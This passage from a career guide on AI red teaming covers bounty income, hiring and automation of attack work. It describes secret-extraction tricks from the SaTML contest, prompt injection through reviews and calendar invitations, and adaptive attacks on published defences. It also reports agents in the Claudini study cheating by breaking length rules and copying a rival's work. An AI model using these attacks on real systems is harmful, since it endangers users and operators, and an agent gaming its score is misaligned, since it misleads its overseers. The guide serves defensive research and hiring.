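| Bounties | 2 × $591 | $1,182 |
| Total | | $2,016, or about $5 an hour |

This average is before tax and the cost of using the models. Income would also be uneven from year to year. With a 10 percent chance of a prize in each of four contests a year, the entrant would win no contest prize in about two years out of three.

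Bounty income may now be higher. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average in November. If the average reward also quadrupled, the entrant would make about $5,560 a year, or $14 an hour.

But AI models have made it easier for everyone else to find flaws too. Google stopped taking product reports through its open-source bounty, which is separate from its AI bounty, after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Valid reports are also more likely to be duplicates, which earn the entrant nothing. Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a bug one model can find is increasingly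 likely to be found by another.

Some published averages are far larger. heise online's *Google* reports that 747 researchers shared $17.1 million from Google in 2025, or about $22,900 each. This average covers all Google products and excludes everyone who looked for flaws but earned nothing.

For most people, then, the money is a bonus, and the better reason to enter is to learn or to build a record.

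### Whether results lead to jobs

A search found no documented case of an employer hiring someone because of a contest or bounty result. Such hires may well happen without being documented, since employers rarely explain publicly why they chose someone. But the claim that contests lead to jobs is unproven.

There is better evidence that good results lead to other opportunities. Members of the winning SaTML teams co-authored the paper on the contest, and the HackAPrompt paper lists a competition winner among its authors. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says the company started its 2025 jailbreak bounty with researchers who had taken part the year before. Companies also use bounties to advertise jobs. The file on OpenAI's website that tells researchers where to report flaws links to the company's security vacancies.

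Even if a competition entrant was documented as having been hired afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the competition helped, because many successful entrants were already well qualified and might have been hired anyway. With one exception, the SaTML paper lists all its authors, including winners, with a university, a research institute or Microsoft. Rehberger was an experienced red teamer before he came second in Microsoft's contest for evading malware detectors.

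Success stories also leave out most entrants. Of the 163 teams that registered for the SaTML contest, 65 submitted attacks and 35 extracted at least one secret. In the HackerOne contest, about 74 of the 504 registrants solved the last challenge. To find out whether contests help people get jobs, researchers would have to follow a whole group of entrants for a few years and compare them with similar people who spent the same hours on something else.

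### What a high rank shows

A high rank is good evidence of persistence. The 65 attacking teams at SaTML averaged more than 2,000 chats each, and only 4 percent of all chats revealed a secret. Most first messages repeated or varied an earlier one.

The winners also found inventive ways around the defences. Many defences planted fake secrets in the prompt. The team WreckTheLine noticed that the same wrong answers kept coming back, guessed that they were decoys, and told the model to ignore each one until the real secret appeared. Other defences changed the capitalisation of every reply, which spoiled the secret. Another team got around this by having the model repeat a word for each character, three times for a digit, four for a lowercase letter and five for a capital. A third team asked the model to repair code that logged in to a server. The request never mentioned the secret, but the model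 often put it into the code.

These teams worked out what each defence was doing and then designed an attack against it, as researchers do when they build adaptive attacks. Some also used the defences to test possible secrets. A filter might react differently when a message contained the real secret, so a team could check a candidate without using one of its ten guesses.

A competition rank doesn't show that someone can design an experiment. A team that gets the secret can move on without learning which part of its prompt mattered or how often the prompt would work on a new defence. An interviewer can ask a candidate to plan a follow-up experiment. A good plan might be to run the winning prompt 50 times on new secrets, then another 50 times with one part removed, and compare the success rates.

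Most contests also supply a small, self-contained target. The SaTML models each had one secret to protect and no customer accounts, databases or logs behind them. A winner may never have had to find the target, work out what it connects to, or decide which of several flaws matters most.

Competitors can capture a flag without explaining how they did it, but a developer has to know how to reproduce a flaw, who could exploit it and what to change. The AI Village contest tested the ability to explain a flaw to some extent, and accepted bounty reports are better evidence of it than a leaderboard rank. A candidate who can share both a contest result and a clear report on a flaw that a company fixed has shown much more than someone with several high ranks.

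### Staying within the rules

A contest permits entrants to attack only its own platform. An entrant who tries a winning prompt on a live product needs separate permission from the product's owner, which a bug bounty's published rules provide.

Those rules define the scope, meaning the systems testers may target and the methods they may use. Anthropic's rules forbid deceiving its employees, overloading its services and attacking other people's accounts. Testers may go only as far as needed to prove the flaw and may not keep any data. They must also sign up with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to every request, which helps Anthropic tell researchers from criminals.

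To test safely whether a calendar invitation can make an AI assistant leak its user's email, a tester creates two accounts, puts a made-up secret in the inbox of one, and sends the invitation from the other. The tester records every attempt, including failures, and stops once the secret has leaked. Sending the invitation to a stranger would be more realistic but would break the rules.

Most programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise to people who, in its "sole determination", act in good faith. Researchers lose the protection if they threaten to publish unless the company pays. The promise covers only Anthropic's own conduct, so a prosecutor or another company can still act, and Anthropic's rules still require researchers to obey the law. This limit matters for agents, which often connect to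 services that other firms run. OpenAI tells people who test such connections to comply with those firms' terms as well.

Coordinated disclosure can delay the public credit that many entrants want. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to reveal nothing, including the flaw's existence, until it gives written permission. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it usually waits 90 days before publication. Starting in January 2027, it will cut that wait to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. These deadlines don't apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

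The private jailbreak programmes are stricter still. A researcher could earn $50,000 from OpenAI and be unable to show the work to an interviewer. It makes sense for a researcher to ask, before signing a non-disclosure agreement, whether the company will at least publicly confirm that they took part and found something.

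## Choosing what to learn as attack work is automated

Someone who starts learning to attack AI systems now may need two or three years to get good at it, and AI agents can already do part of the work. Studies comparing people with programs and recent tests of what agents can do alone give a rough idea of which skills will keep their value.

### Programs and hand-typed attacks

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free contest site run by Dreadnode where users attack language models to capture flags. Their co-authors include Pearce and Landers, who copied the spam filter in 2019. Users can type prompts into a web page or send them from a program, for which the site supplies sample code. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges.

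The researchers treated each user's work on each challenge as one case, and called it automated if a program did any of the work. Only 347 cases, about 5 percent, were automated. Users solved 69.5 percent of the automated cases and 47.6 percent of the manual ones. Among the automated cases, users solved 76.9 percent when they relied entirely on a program and 63.1 percent when they also worked by hand.

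Learning to write such a program may raise a user's success rate by less than 22 percentage points, because users chose their own method. People who can write the program probably know more about models and would probably have beaten the average by hand too. Suppose that skilled users solve 70 percent of challenges with either method, everyone else solves 47 percent, and only skilled users write programs. The results would look much like Crucible's even though the programs made no difference.

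The way the researchers sorted sessions makes the comparison harder to interpret. Users hadn't recorded which method they used, so the researchers relied on rules, a trained classifier and two language models. One rule labelled sessions with ten or fewer prompts manual, and another labelled those with more than 1,000 automated. Somebody who typed three prompts and lost interest therefore counts as a manual failure, so the study partly compares people who gave up with people who kept going. The two language models' results also differed considerably, with one classifying 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

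Mulla and colleagues point out that people have more reason to write a program for a hard challenge, so the overall figures could also understate the benefit of automation. The same tendency distorts the timings. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated users took 11.6, but people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

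Automation very likely does help, mainly because a program can try many more prompts than a person can. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual ones averaged 8. About 2 percent of all attempts on the site succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2 percent chance, a session of 8 attempts would have about a 15 percent chance of at least one success, and a session of 472 would almost never fail. Real attempts aren't independent, because variations on a bad idea tend to fail too. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign each user some challenges to attack by hand and others to attack with a program, and allow the same time for both.

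### A crowd and one search program

*The Attacker Moves Second*, whose prize money was the basis for the earlier estimate of contest income, also compares people with a program. In it, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks, adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

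For prompt injection, the researchers used a search program in which one language model proposes attacks, another rates how close they came to succeeding, and the program builds on the best ones. The program and the contest entrants faced the same 29 scenarios, each with its own model, defence and task. The entrants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 20 (69 percent).

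The crowd had a large advantage. Up to 500 people tried each scenario, and it counted as a human success if any of them broke it. If each person had only a 5 percent chance, 100 people working independently would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The program got one run per scenario, with at most 800 queries. The researchers expect that more runs would help it a lot, because results varied widely from run to run. But more runs would not help if the program failed on the same nine scenarios every time.

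A comparison with individuals is fairer. Three people each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two people did worse than the program. Three people are too few to say much about human attackers in general, and anyone who attempts every scenario is unusually keen. They also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. Still, a single run of a good program in 2025 already seems to have been about as effective as a dedicated individual.

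The program also had plenty of human help. The researchers picked the type of attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. They checked the successes by hand because an automated attacker can earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Against one defence, an attacker trained to make a model output a certain phrase learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score but was not a valid test of the defence. The program did better when the researchers gave it more information. It beat a defence called MELON 76 percent of the time on one model without a description of how MELON worked, and 95 percent of the time with a full one.

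### Agents that design attacks

Breaking published defences is standard training for a doctoral student, so agents that can do it compete directly with people on the academic route. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for a defence against adversarial examples and asked them to break it. Their agent broke 75 percent of 24 defences that Google had rewritten as exercises, but only 13 percent of the 51 implementations from real research projects. Another agent broke 54 percent of the exercises and 21 percent of the real implementations.

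Real research code is often badly documented and depends on outdated software. Carlini and colleagues couldn't get most of their candidate projects to run after a few hours of work. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the 21 percent is useful mainly as a starting point.

A year later, agents were inventing attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents more than 30 existing methods for finding strings of tokens that make a model misbehave, and a program to score new methods. The agents wrote a new method, tested it, studied the result and tried again. A person stepped in only if the agents got stuck or cheated.

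The best method got harmful requests past one of OpenAI's safety filters up to 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 50 percent for earlier methods. In a second test, agents developed methods on three small models, and the researchers then tried those methods on a larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best of them succeeded every time, while the best existing method succeeded 82 percent of the time, even after automated tuning. The agents had never worked on the larger model, so this is good evidence that their methods are better in general.

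All of these attacks need the model's weights. The agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning published methods. When one agent started with a single method and an internet connection, its best attack had an error of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. But human researchers also do much of their work by combining known ideas, and *Claudini* used models older than today's best.

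The agents also cheated. One ran out of real improvements, so it used longer strings than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. Its score on the training examples improved, but the attack did no better on new ones. Another agent looked at a rival agent's work on the same machines and tried to build on it, so the researchers had to stop the run and restart it from an earlier point.

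Agents have made progress on other attacks too, though sometimes on only one step. In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026), agents design the calculation that estimates whether a record was in a model's training data, but they don't yet decide which queries to send.

### When an automated attacker is too weak

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that rewrites prompt injections to get past a given defence, using only whether each attempt succeeds as feedback. They tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed attacks often made a defence look much safer than it was. PIGuard, a filter that detects injections, stopped every fixed attack on one model, but the adaptive program succeeded 28 percent of the time. Some defences that restrict what an agent may do resisted the adaptive attacks better.

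The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* had beaten PIGuard between 49 and 71 percent of the time. It attacked different models and had access to the filter's confidence scores, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a company could get a very different idea of its risk depending on which of the two programs it ran.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, shows how hard these results can be to interpret. It tested AutoDojo on one model, where AutoDojo did little better than the original fixed attacks. The paper left AutoDojo out of its main tests because it put too little pressure on the defence, and said that stronger attacks were needed. That was a sensible decision, but it depended on the researchers' judgment. Another team could have reported the same low number as proof that its defence worked, much as some of the teams in the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients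 did.

A simple check is to run the automated attacker on the same system without the defence. If it rarely succeeds there either, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works.

### Experiments and intrusions without people

Designing experiments is the core of the machine-learning half of the job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a human expert proposed the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them in either case, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the result. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers kept the best attempt.

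Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

These tasks came with a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see the score. Still, it fits the pattern that agents do best when success is easy to check. That is bad news for people who attack models for a living, because success in their work is often very easy to check, for example by whether the model reveals a secret.

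Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so the models' lack of originality is a weak argument for keeping people.

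*TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. A separate Anthropic benchmark tests whether models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers. People agree with its answers only about 77 percent of the time, even though its designers looked for cases on which researchers agree. Such frequent disagreement among experts makes it hard to train or test a model on this judgement, which is one reason to expect the skill of choosing problems to stay useful longer. The disagreement also makes the skill hard to prove to an employer.

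The strongest recent evidence in offensive security is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models had no human help, and the institute hadn't planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

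The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Someone using the public version against a well-defended company would have a harder time. Still, the test suggests that agents could do much of the work of stealing model weights from a company's servers. It doesn't show that an agent could plan a poisoning attack, because the target was an ordinary network.

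A model can still fail on the hardest targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent in each of the first three categories.

### Whether employers will still need hybrid researchers

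Automation may well remove the need for researchers who combine machine learning and offensive security. They are valuable partly because so few people have learned both fields, and agents can now do much of the work in each at a far lower cost than people. A penetration tester can ask an agent to design machine-learning experiments, and a machine-learning researcher can ask one to look for a way into a server.

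The opposing view is that the work will move to writing threat models, judging results and building automated attackers. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026) describes such a change from experience as head of Google's red teams. Red teaming used to mean manual exercises, but Fabian now advises teams to gradually build an agent that attacks as a real intruder's agent would. In each exercise, the team automates one part of an attack, such as reconnaissance or moving between machines, and later it connects the parts to run a whole attack.

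Fabian writes about attacks on organisations in general, and gives no figures for how many people the new approach needs or how well it works. But people did this sort of work in all the automated projects below.

| Project | What the program or agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Searched for attacks | Chose the method for each defence and checked successes |
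| *Claudini* | Wrote and tested attack methods | Supplied earlier methods, set the score and stopped cheating |
| Ma and colleagues | Rewrote injections for each defence | Decided what the attacker could see and change |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Chose experiments | Chose the problems and confirmed suspected cheating |
| AI Security Institute | Found a way into the network and used it | Built the network and set the goal |

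The second view fits the evidence better for now, but the new work could be automated too. The *Claudini* agents were building automated attackers. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for cheating in every run, and people reviewed only the submissions it flagged. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that models used as judges can be fooled. That is a reason to keep people involved, but it would be a weaker one if the judges improved.

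Even if the work moves, there may be fewer jobs. One person supervising twenty agents might replace several testers, or the employer might keep everyone and use the agents to test many more systems. None of these studies measured how many people a team needs.

### What to learn now

Threat modelling looks like the most useful skill to learn, because an agent given the wrong threat model can produce an impressive result that doesn't matter. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked much more often when a user told an agent to do whatever a message asked than when the user spelled out the action. A test that included only precise requests would therefore have made the agents look safer than they are in normal use. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of its scenarios.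 It suggests testing those defences on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads. A researcher has to understand both the product and the attack to see that such a choice is necessary.

A learner can practise by taking a published attack, listing everything the attacker must be able to write, see and repeat, and working out which of those assumptions would fail in a real product.

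The next skill to learn is judging results. A learner can ask an agent to improve an attack on the learner's own small model, then try to show that the improvement isn't real. The learner can repeat the best result with different random starting points, test it on new examples, and read a sample of the successes to see whether they achieve the attacker's goal. Penetration testers will probably have more to learn here.

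Building automated attackers is worth learning too, but the details will go out of date quickly, so it makes sense to spend less time on any particular tool and more on defining a score that an agent can't easily cheat. Learners should also practise limiting what an agent can reach and spend, a skill that machine-learning researchers are less likely to have. The *Claudini* agent that looked at a rival's work did little harm on a research cluster, but an agent that accesses the wrong machine on a client's network could break the rules of engagement, and the tester would have to explain it.

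The skills losing value fastest are tuning an attack's settings, writing standard attack code and typing variations of a prompt. A beginner should still do each by hand at least once, because it is hard to spot mistakes in work one has never done. After that, practice is better spent checking an agent's attempts at the same tasks.

Any list like this may be wrong within a year. Every six months or so, a researcher can give a current agent a project they once did by hand, note which steps it gets wrong, and spend the next few months on those steps.

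## Hiring one person with both skills or pairing two specialists

A manager who needs people to attack AI systems can hire one researcher skilled in both machine learning and offensive security, or pair a specialist in each. The usual argument for pairing is that researchers with both skills are too hard to find.

### How scarce hybrid researchers are

Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, said in 2023, soon after Google announced its AI red team, that few people can both break into systems and poison models. But pairing a hacker with a machine-learning specialist works just as well, Fabian says in Help Net Security's *Google’s AI Red Team*. A year later, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, an article on Microsoft's website, Ray called expert red teamers "a limited resource". Both companies were hiring, so they probably knew the market. But neither gave figures, and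 both were explaining decisions they had already made. Google had set up a separate AI team, and Microsoft had released tools to help red teamers get more done.

A few small studies record what practitioners have studied. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups that used machine learning. Of the 14 who described their education, 12 had studied machine learning, and six of those had also studied security. Only two had completed lecture courses in both. Having studied a subject also doesn't guarantee expertise in it. Most interviewees knew few of the attacks on models, and some confused them with ordinary security problems such as protecting cryptographic keys.

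For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Nine had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had worked in both. This overlap doesn't show that the combination is common, because the researchers recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network, and chose only people who worked in at least one of the two fields. They also report that people with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. That contrast is too weak for a manager to conclude that machine-learning candidates don't care about security. The sample was small, and for work experience, the probability of seeing a link at least as strong by chance was 3.5 percent for security and 5.6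 percent for machine learning.

Two other interview studies are no use for the count because they left out most hackers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of harmful prompts, 15 of them doctoral students, and excluded projects on security exploits. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) interviewed 17 people in China who work in or near AI red teaming, and excluded those whose work didn't concern harm to users. More than half of the 17 had less than a year's experience.

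Employers may be partly responsible for the shortage. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, all of which considered the security of their AI systems important. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to attacks on machine learning. Few people will spend years learning a second profession if hardly anyone will pay for it. Demand has grown since then. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, recalls a joke that everyone in the field used to fit into a 14-foot catamaran. The article ranks AI red teaming among the fastest-growing specialities in security.

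### What the workforce surveys count

The large surveys of security staff cover AI skills but don't count people who can attack models. ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, surveyed 16,029 people for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). Respondents named AI most often as a skill their teams needed, at 41 percent. Asked which AI skills mattered, 42 percent chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, and 35 percent chose defending AI models from attack. Much of the demand for "AI skills" is therefore for people who can use AI in ordinary security work.

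ISC2 used to publish an estimate of the workforce gap, the difference between the number of security staff organisations said they needed and the number working. It dropped the estimate in 2025 because respondents had come to see a lack of skills as a bigger problem than a lack of staff.

SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports the same shift in a survey of 947 people. Asked to choose, 60 percent said their organisation's greater problem was not having the right staff, and 40 percent said not having enough. SANS sells training, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Two other figures count job titles rather than skills. Among organisations adding roles because of AI, 34 percent had filled a post for an AI or machine-learning security specialist, and SANS's head of research found more than 2,500 open advertisements for AI and machine-learning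 security engineers in March 2026.

Nobody appears to have counted the people who can do both machine learning and offensive security. A shortage is plausible, and a manager should allow plenty of time for the search. In the SANS survey, 55 percent of senior security hires took six months or longer.

### How Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft staff their teams

Fabian leads two teams at Google, a traditional red team that breaks into systems and an AI red team that attacks models. He gives Help Net Security a hypothetical example of how they work together. The traditional team compromises an employee and gets into Google's internal systems, then the AI team uses that access to plant a backdoor in a model. Traditional red teamers can usually try to exploit a possible flaw straight away, but the AI team often has to research whether a theoretical attack works in practice first. A manager who gives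 both specialists the same two-week deadline will probably get the break-in but not the attack on the model.

Google's view of the skills required has also changed. In 2023, Fabian said that attacking machine learning required a very deep understanding of it. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) say that a strong attacker mindset is the most critical asset, that most red teams already have it, and that many attacks, such as prompt injection, don't require a doctorate. Google's targets have changed too, since its language models can now read documents and take actions for users. Fabian and Rosenblatt still recommend combining both kinds of expertise whenever possible.

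NVIDIA puts offensive security staff and data scientists on the same team, or on neighbouring ones, so they learn from each other. Its red teamers have contributed to academic papers, and its data scientists have received credit for entries in the CVE list of security flaws. NVIDIA calls the improvement "undeniable" but gives no comparison with separate teams.

Microsoft's AI red team started with security experts and later merged with a group that studied harm from AI. By 2024 it had added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, according to Ray. It now also has a psychologist and a bioweapons expert. Microsoft needs this range because the team also tests for harmful content, so a company that only wants to know whether attackers can steal its data doesn't need it. Microsoft keeps the AI team separate from its traditional red team, but Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical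 lead, told CSO Online that agents are pushing the two together because an agent can have both the flaws of ordinary software and those of a model.

In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced a network of outside specialists who join tests that need particular knowledge, such as a language or a class of attack. The company also gave money to 18 university labs with no conditions attached, so the labs aren't obliged to work for it. A smaller employer could get much of the benefit of such a network by paying a university researcher for a few days per project.

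Pairing can work on a very small scale. When Pearce, a red-team lead, and Severi, a doctoral student, gave their 2021 talk on attacking machine learning, they spent much of it translating between the two professions. To explain how saving an image as a JPG can ruin an attack, they asked the hackers in the audience whether they had ever encoded a payload, the code an attack delivers, and gotten back something slightly different. They also listed academic attack algorithms alongside the file types and email headers that a tester should look for. Severi later co-authored the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team.

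These companies show that several arrangements are workable. None has published results that would show which finds more flaws for the same money.

### When a pair is enough

*AI red teaming tradecraft*, a 2023 talk by Google and DeepMind staff, suggests matching the team to the target. It says a traditional red team may be enough for a machine-learning API. For model development, the traditional team tests the infrastructure and suppliers while the machine-learning team tries to anticipate new attacks. Products with machine learning built in need both teams, along with people who test for harmful content.

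The advice about APIs now looks too optimistic, because a traditional red team would probably have missed the 2024 attack that extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models. It makes more sense to look at how work passes between the two specialists.

A pair works well when one specialist can hand the other something complete, such as write access to a training folder or a file of model responses. For example, in the attack on hidden reasoning traces, a penetration tester could have found that the API accepted encrypted blocks from other conversations, then passed the recovered text to a machine-learning specialist to check.

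Pairing works less well when noticing the flaw takes both kinds of knowledge. Pearce and Landers, for example, could copy the spam filter because they spotted the scores in email headers. A penetration tester who didn't know machine learning might have dismissed those numbers as diagnostic information, and a machine-learning researcher might never have read the headers. But a pair may only need one member who knows enough of the other's field to recognise such an opportunity.

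A pair can also make mistakes where their work meets. Suppose a tester gets access to a training folder, and a machine-learning specialist writes 250 poisoned documents to put in it. A cleaning program then deletes near-duplicates, leaving only ten. Both specialists did their part correctly, but neither checked how the folder would be processed before training.

Before advertising the job, a manager can write down each hand-off between the two specialists in the projects planned for the next year. If each one fits in a sentence, such as "the tester gets write access to the folder, and the training program reads it without filtering", a pair should be enough. If the team doesn't yet know what kind of flaw it is looking for, it is worth searching longer for someone with both skills. A team that already has several specialists may need only one such person, to plan the attacks and check the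 hand-offs.

An employer that can afford only one post should hire for the skill most of its projects need and borrow someone who has the other. That skill is usually offensive security for a company that tests agents, and it is machine learning for one that wants to know how poisoned data affects its models. Hiring two specialists means paying two salaries, but an employer that relies on one person for both skills loses both if that person leaves.

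### What two advertisements ask for

Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a job attacking AI agents while other teams are still designing them. Applicants need five years' experience in red teaming, offensive security or adversarial machine learning, so people from either security or machine learning can apply. They must also understand how language models and agents work, and have developed exploits for generative models, such as prompt injection or training-data extraction. These requirements exclude penetration testers who have never attacked a model and machine-learning researchers who have only built defences.

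The advertisement doesn't require a doctorate, publications or experience training a model. It lists coding only as a preferred skill, although the person hired will have to turn manual attacks into automated tests. Another preferred skill is turning "complex probabilistic risks" into fixes that developers can make, which requires some skill in both professions. The advertisement doesn't specify whether doctoral research counts towards the five years, so a recent graduate would need to ask.

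Part of the text seems to belong to another job. It describes a software engineer who tests agents in 3D games and tries out algorithms on robots. An applicant should give more weight to the listed duties than to the general description.

AI is mostly the tool in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role, though the title suggests a similar job. The person hired will build systems that find and fix software flaws, and run experiments on how well models can hack. In one sample project, AI attackers compete with AI defenders on a network. Anthropic looks for deep expertise in security, research experience with AI agents, strong Python skills and the ability to design experiments quickly. It lists offensive security research, along with a record in contests or bug bounties, only as something strong candidates "may also have".

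A good applicant for the Anthropic job might never have attacked a model, and a specialist in data poisoning might be a poor fit for it. Both jobs suit people who know security and can run experiments, but an employer that copied the Anthropic advertisement to find someone to attack its own chatbot would attract many unsuitable applicants. Two advertisements from frontier labs are also weak evidence of what banks or consultancies want.

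### A selection procedure

The procedure below is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has tested whether it predicts who will do the job well, and each team should adjust the pass marks by having its own staff take the test.

The first step is a half-hour conversation about one piece of the candidate's work, such as a paper, a flaw report or a code repository. The interviewer asks what the candidate did personally, what failed, and how they knew the result was real. Testers whose best work is in confidential client reports can describe an attack on a practice system instead.

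The next step is a paid task of about four hours on a toy system. The candidate attacks a small web shop whose AI assistant can read product reviews, look up a customer's order and post public replies. The candidate controls one account, and a program plays a second customer who asks the assistant about a product. The goal is to get that customer's made-up address. A good candidate will work out that hidden instructions in a review may get the assistant to look up the customer's order and post the address publicly. A page of rules lists what the candidate may attack and puts the shop's payment server off limits.

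The employer also gives the candidate a claim to check. The shop's developers say that a new filter cut successful attacks from four in ten attempts to one in ten. With only ten attempts with the filter and ten without, a difference at least that large would appear about 30 percent of the time even if the filter did nothing. A candidate who understands experiments should notice this and run perhaps 100 attempts each way. If the rates are still 40 and 10 percent, chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. The best candidates will also write new attacks designed to get past the filter.

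Candidates should be free to use AI tools, since they will use them on the job. The employer should first try the task on a current AI agent and award few points for anything the agent can do alone. After the task, an interviewer changes one thing, for instance by having the assistant summarise the reviews before acting on them. The candidate predicts how the change will affect the attack, and then the candidate and interviewer run it together.

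| Half | Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive security | Finding a way in | Gets no private data | Gets the address once | Gets it and shows which permissions allowed it |
| | Following the rules | Attacks the payment server | Stays within the rules but keeps a poor log | Stays within the rules and logs every attempt |
| | Reporting | Sends a screenshot | Gives steps that others can repeat | Also proposes a fix that doesn't rely on the model behaving well |
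| Machine learning | Measuring the attack | Reports one success | Counts successes and attempts | Also compares with a run without the attack, and gives a range |
| | Checking the filter | Accepts the claim | Says ten attempts are too few | Runs a larger test with new attacks |
| | Explaining the result | Guesses | Gives a plausible reason | Tests the reason by changing one thing |

Two people should mark each half separately, without seeing the candidate's name or CV. An employer with nobody qualified to mark one half should pay an outsider to do it. The employer should reject any candidate who attacks the payment server, whatever their other scores.

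A candidate for a hybrid post needs at least 4 of the 6 points in both machine learning and offensive security, and the employer ranks candidates by their lower score. Each specialist in a pair needs at least 5 points in their own field and 2 in the other.

Suppose Ana scores 6 in security and 1 in machine learning, Chloe scores 1 and 6, and Ben scores 4 in both. Only Ben qualifies for the hybrid post. Ana and Chloe have complementary strengths, but each scores too low in the other's field to follow the other's work. The employer could hire one of them with a better-matched partner, or give both some training before their first project.

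### How hiring goes wrong

Many employers would reject Ben. If the security interviewers and the machine-learning interviewers each put forward only their favourite candidate, Ana and Chloe go through and Ben, who is second on both lists, does not. Interviewers from each profession should check that a candidate reaches the minimum in their own field, and leave the ranking to someone who sees both scores.

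Interviewers also judge candidates by what their own profession values. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they disliked work based on rewriting prompts because it contributed little technically. Someone with that opinion could easily reject a tester whose best attack was a single well-chosen sentence. A penetration tester might be just as unimpressed by a researcher who spent a year showing that a defence was 20 points less accurate than claimed.

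Two machine-learning interviewers may not agree either. Of the 22 people in the same study, 20 saw red teaming as a search for attacks, which they judged by success rate and variety. The other two saw it as detecting harmful content, which they judged against labelled examples. Interviewers should agree on what counts as a good answer before they meet candidates.

Hiring filters screen out some candidates before the interview. In the SANS Institute survey, 64 percent of organisations used certificates to confirm people's skills, while academic degrees came last among hiring priorities, at 17 percent. A security department that screens for certificates may reject a doctoral researcher who has none, and a research lab that insists on publications will lose testers who have spent ten years writing private reports.

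Long lists of requirements also rule out most applicants. If one applicant in five meets each of four unrelated requirements, only one in 625 meets all four. ISC2 advises employers to train their current staff before trying to hire "unicorn professionals with all the skills required". That is sensible for a company that already employs a good penetration tester or machine-learning researcher and can give them several months to learn. It is less useful to a company that has neither, or that has to test a product next month.

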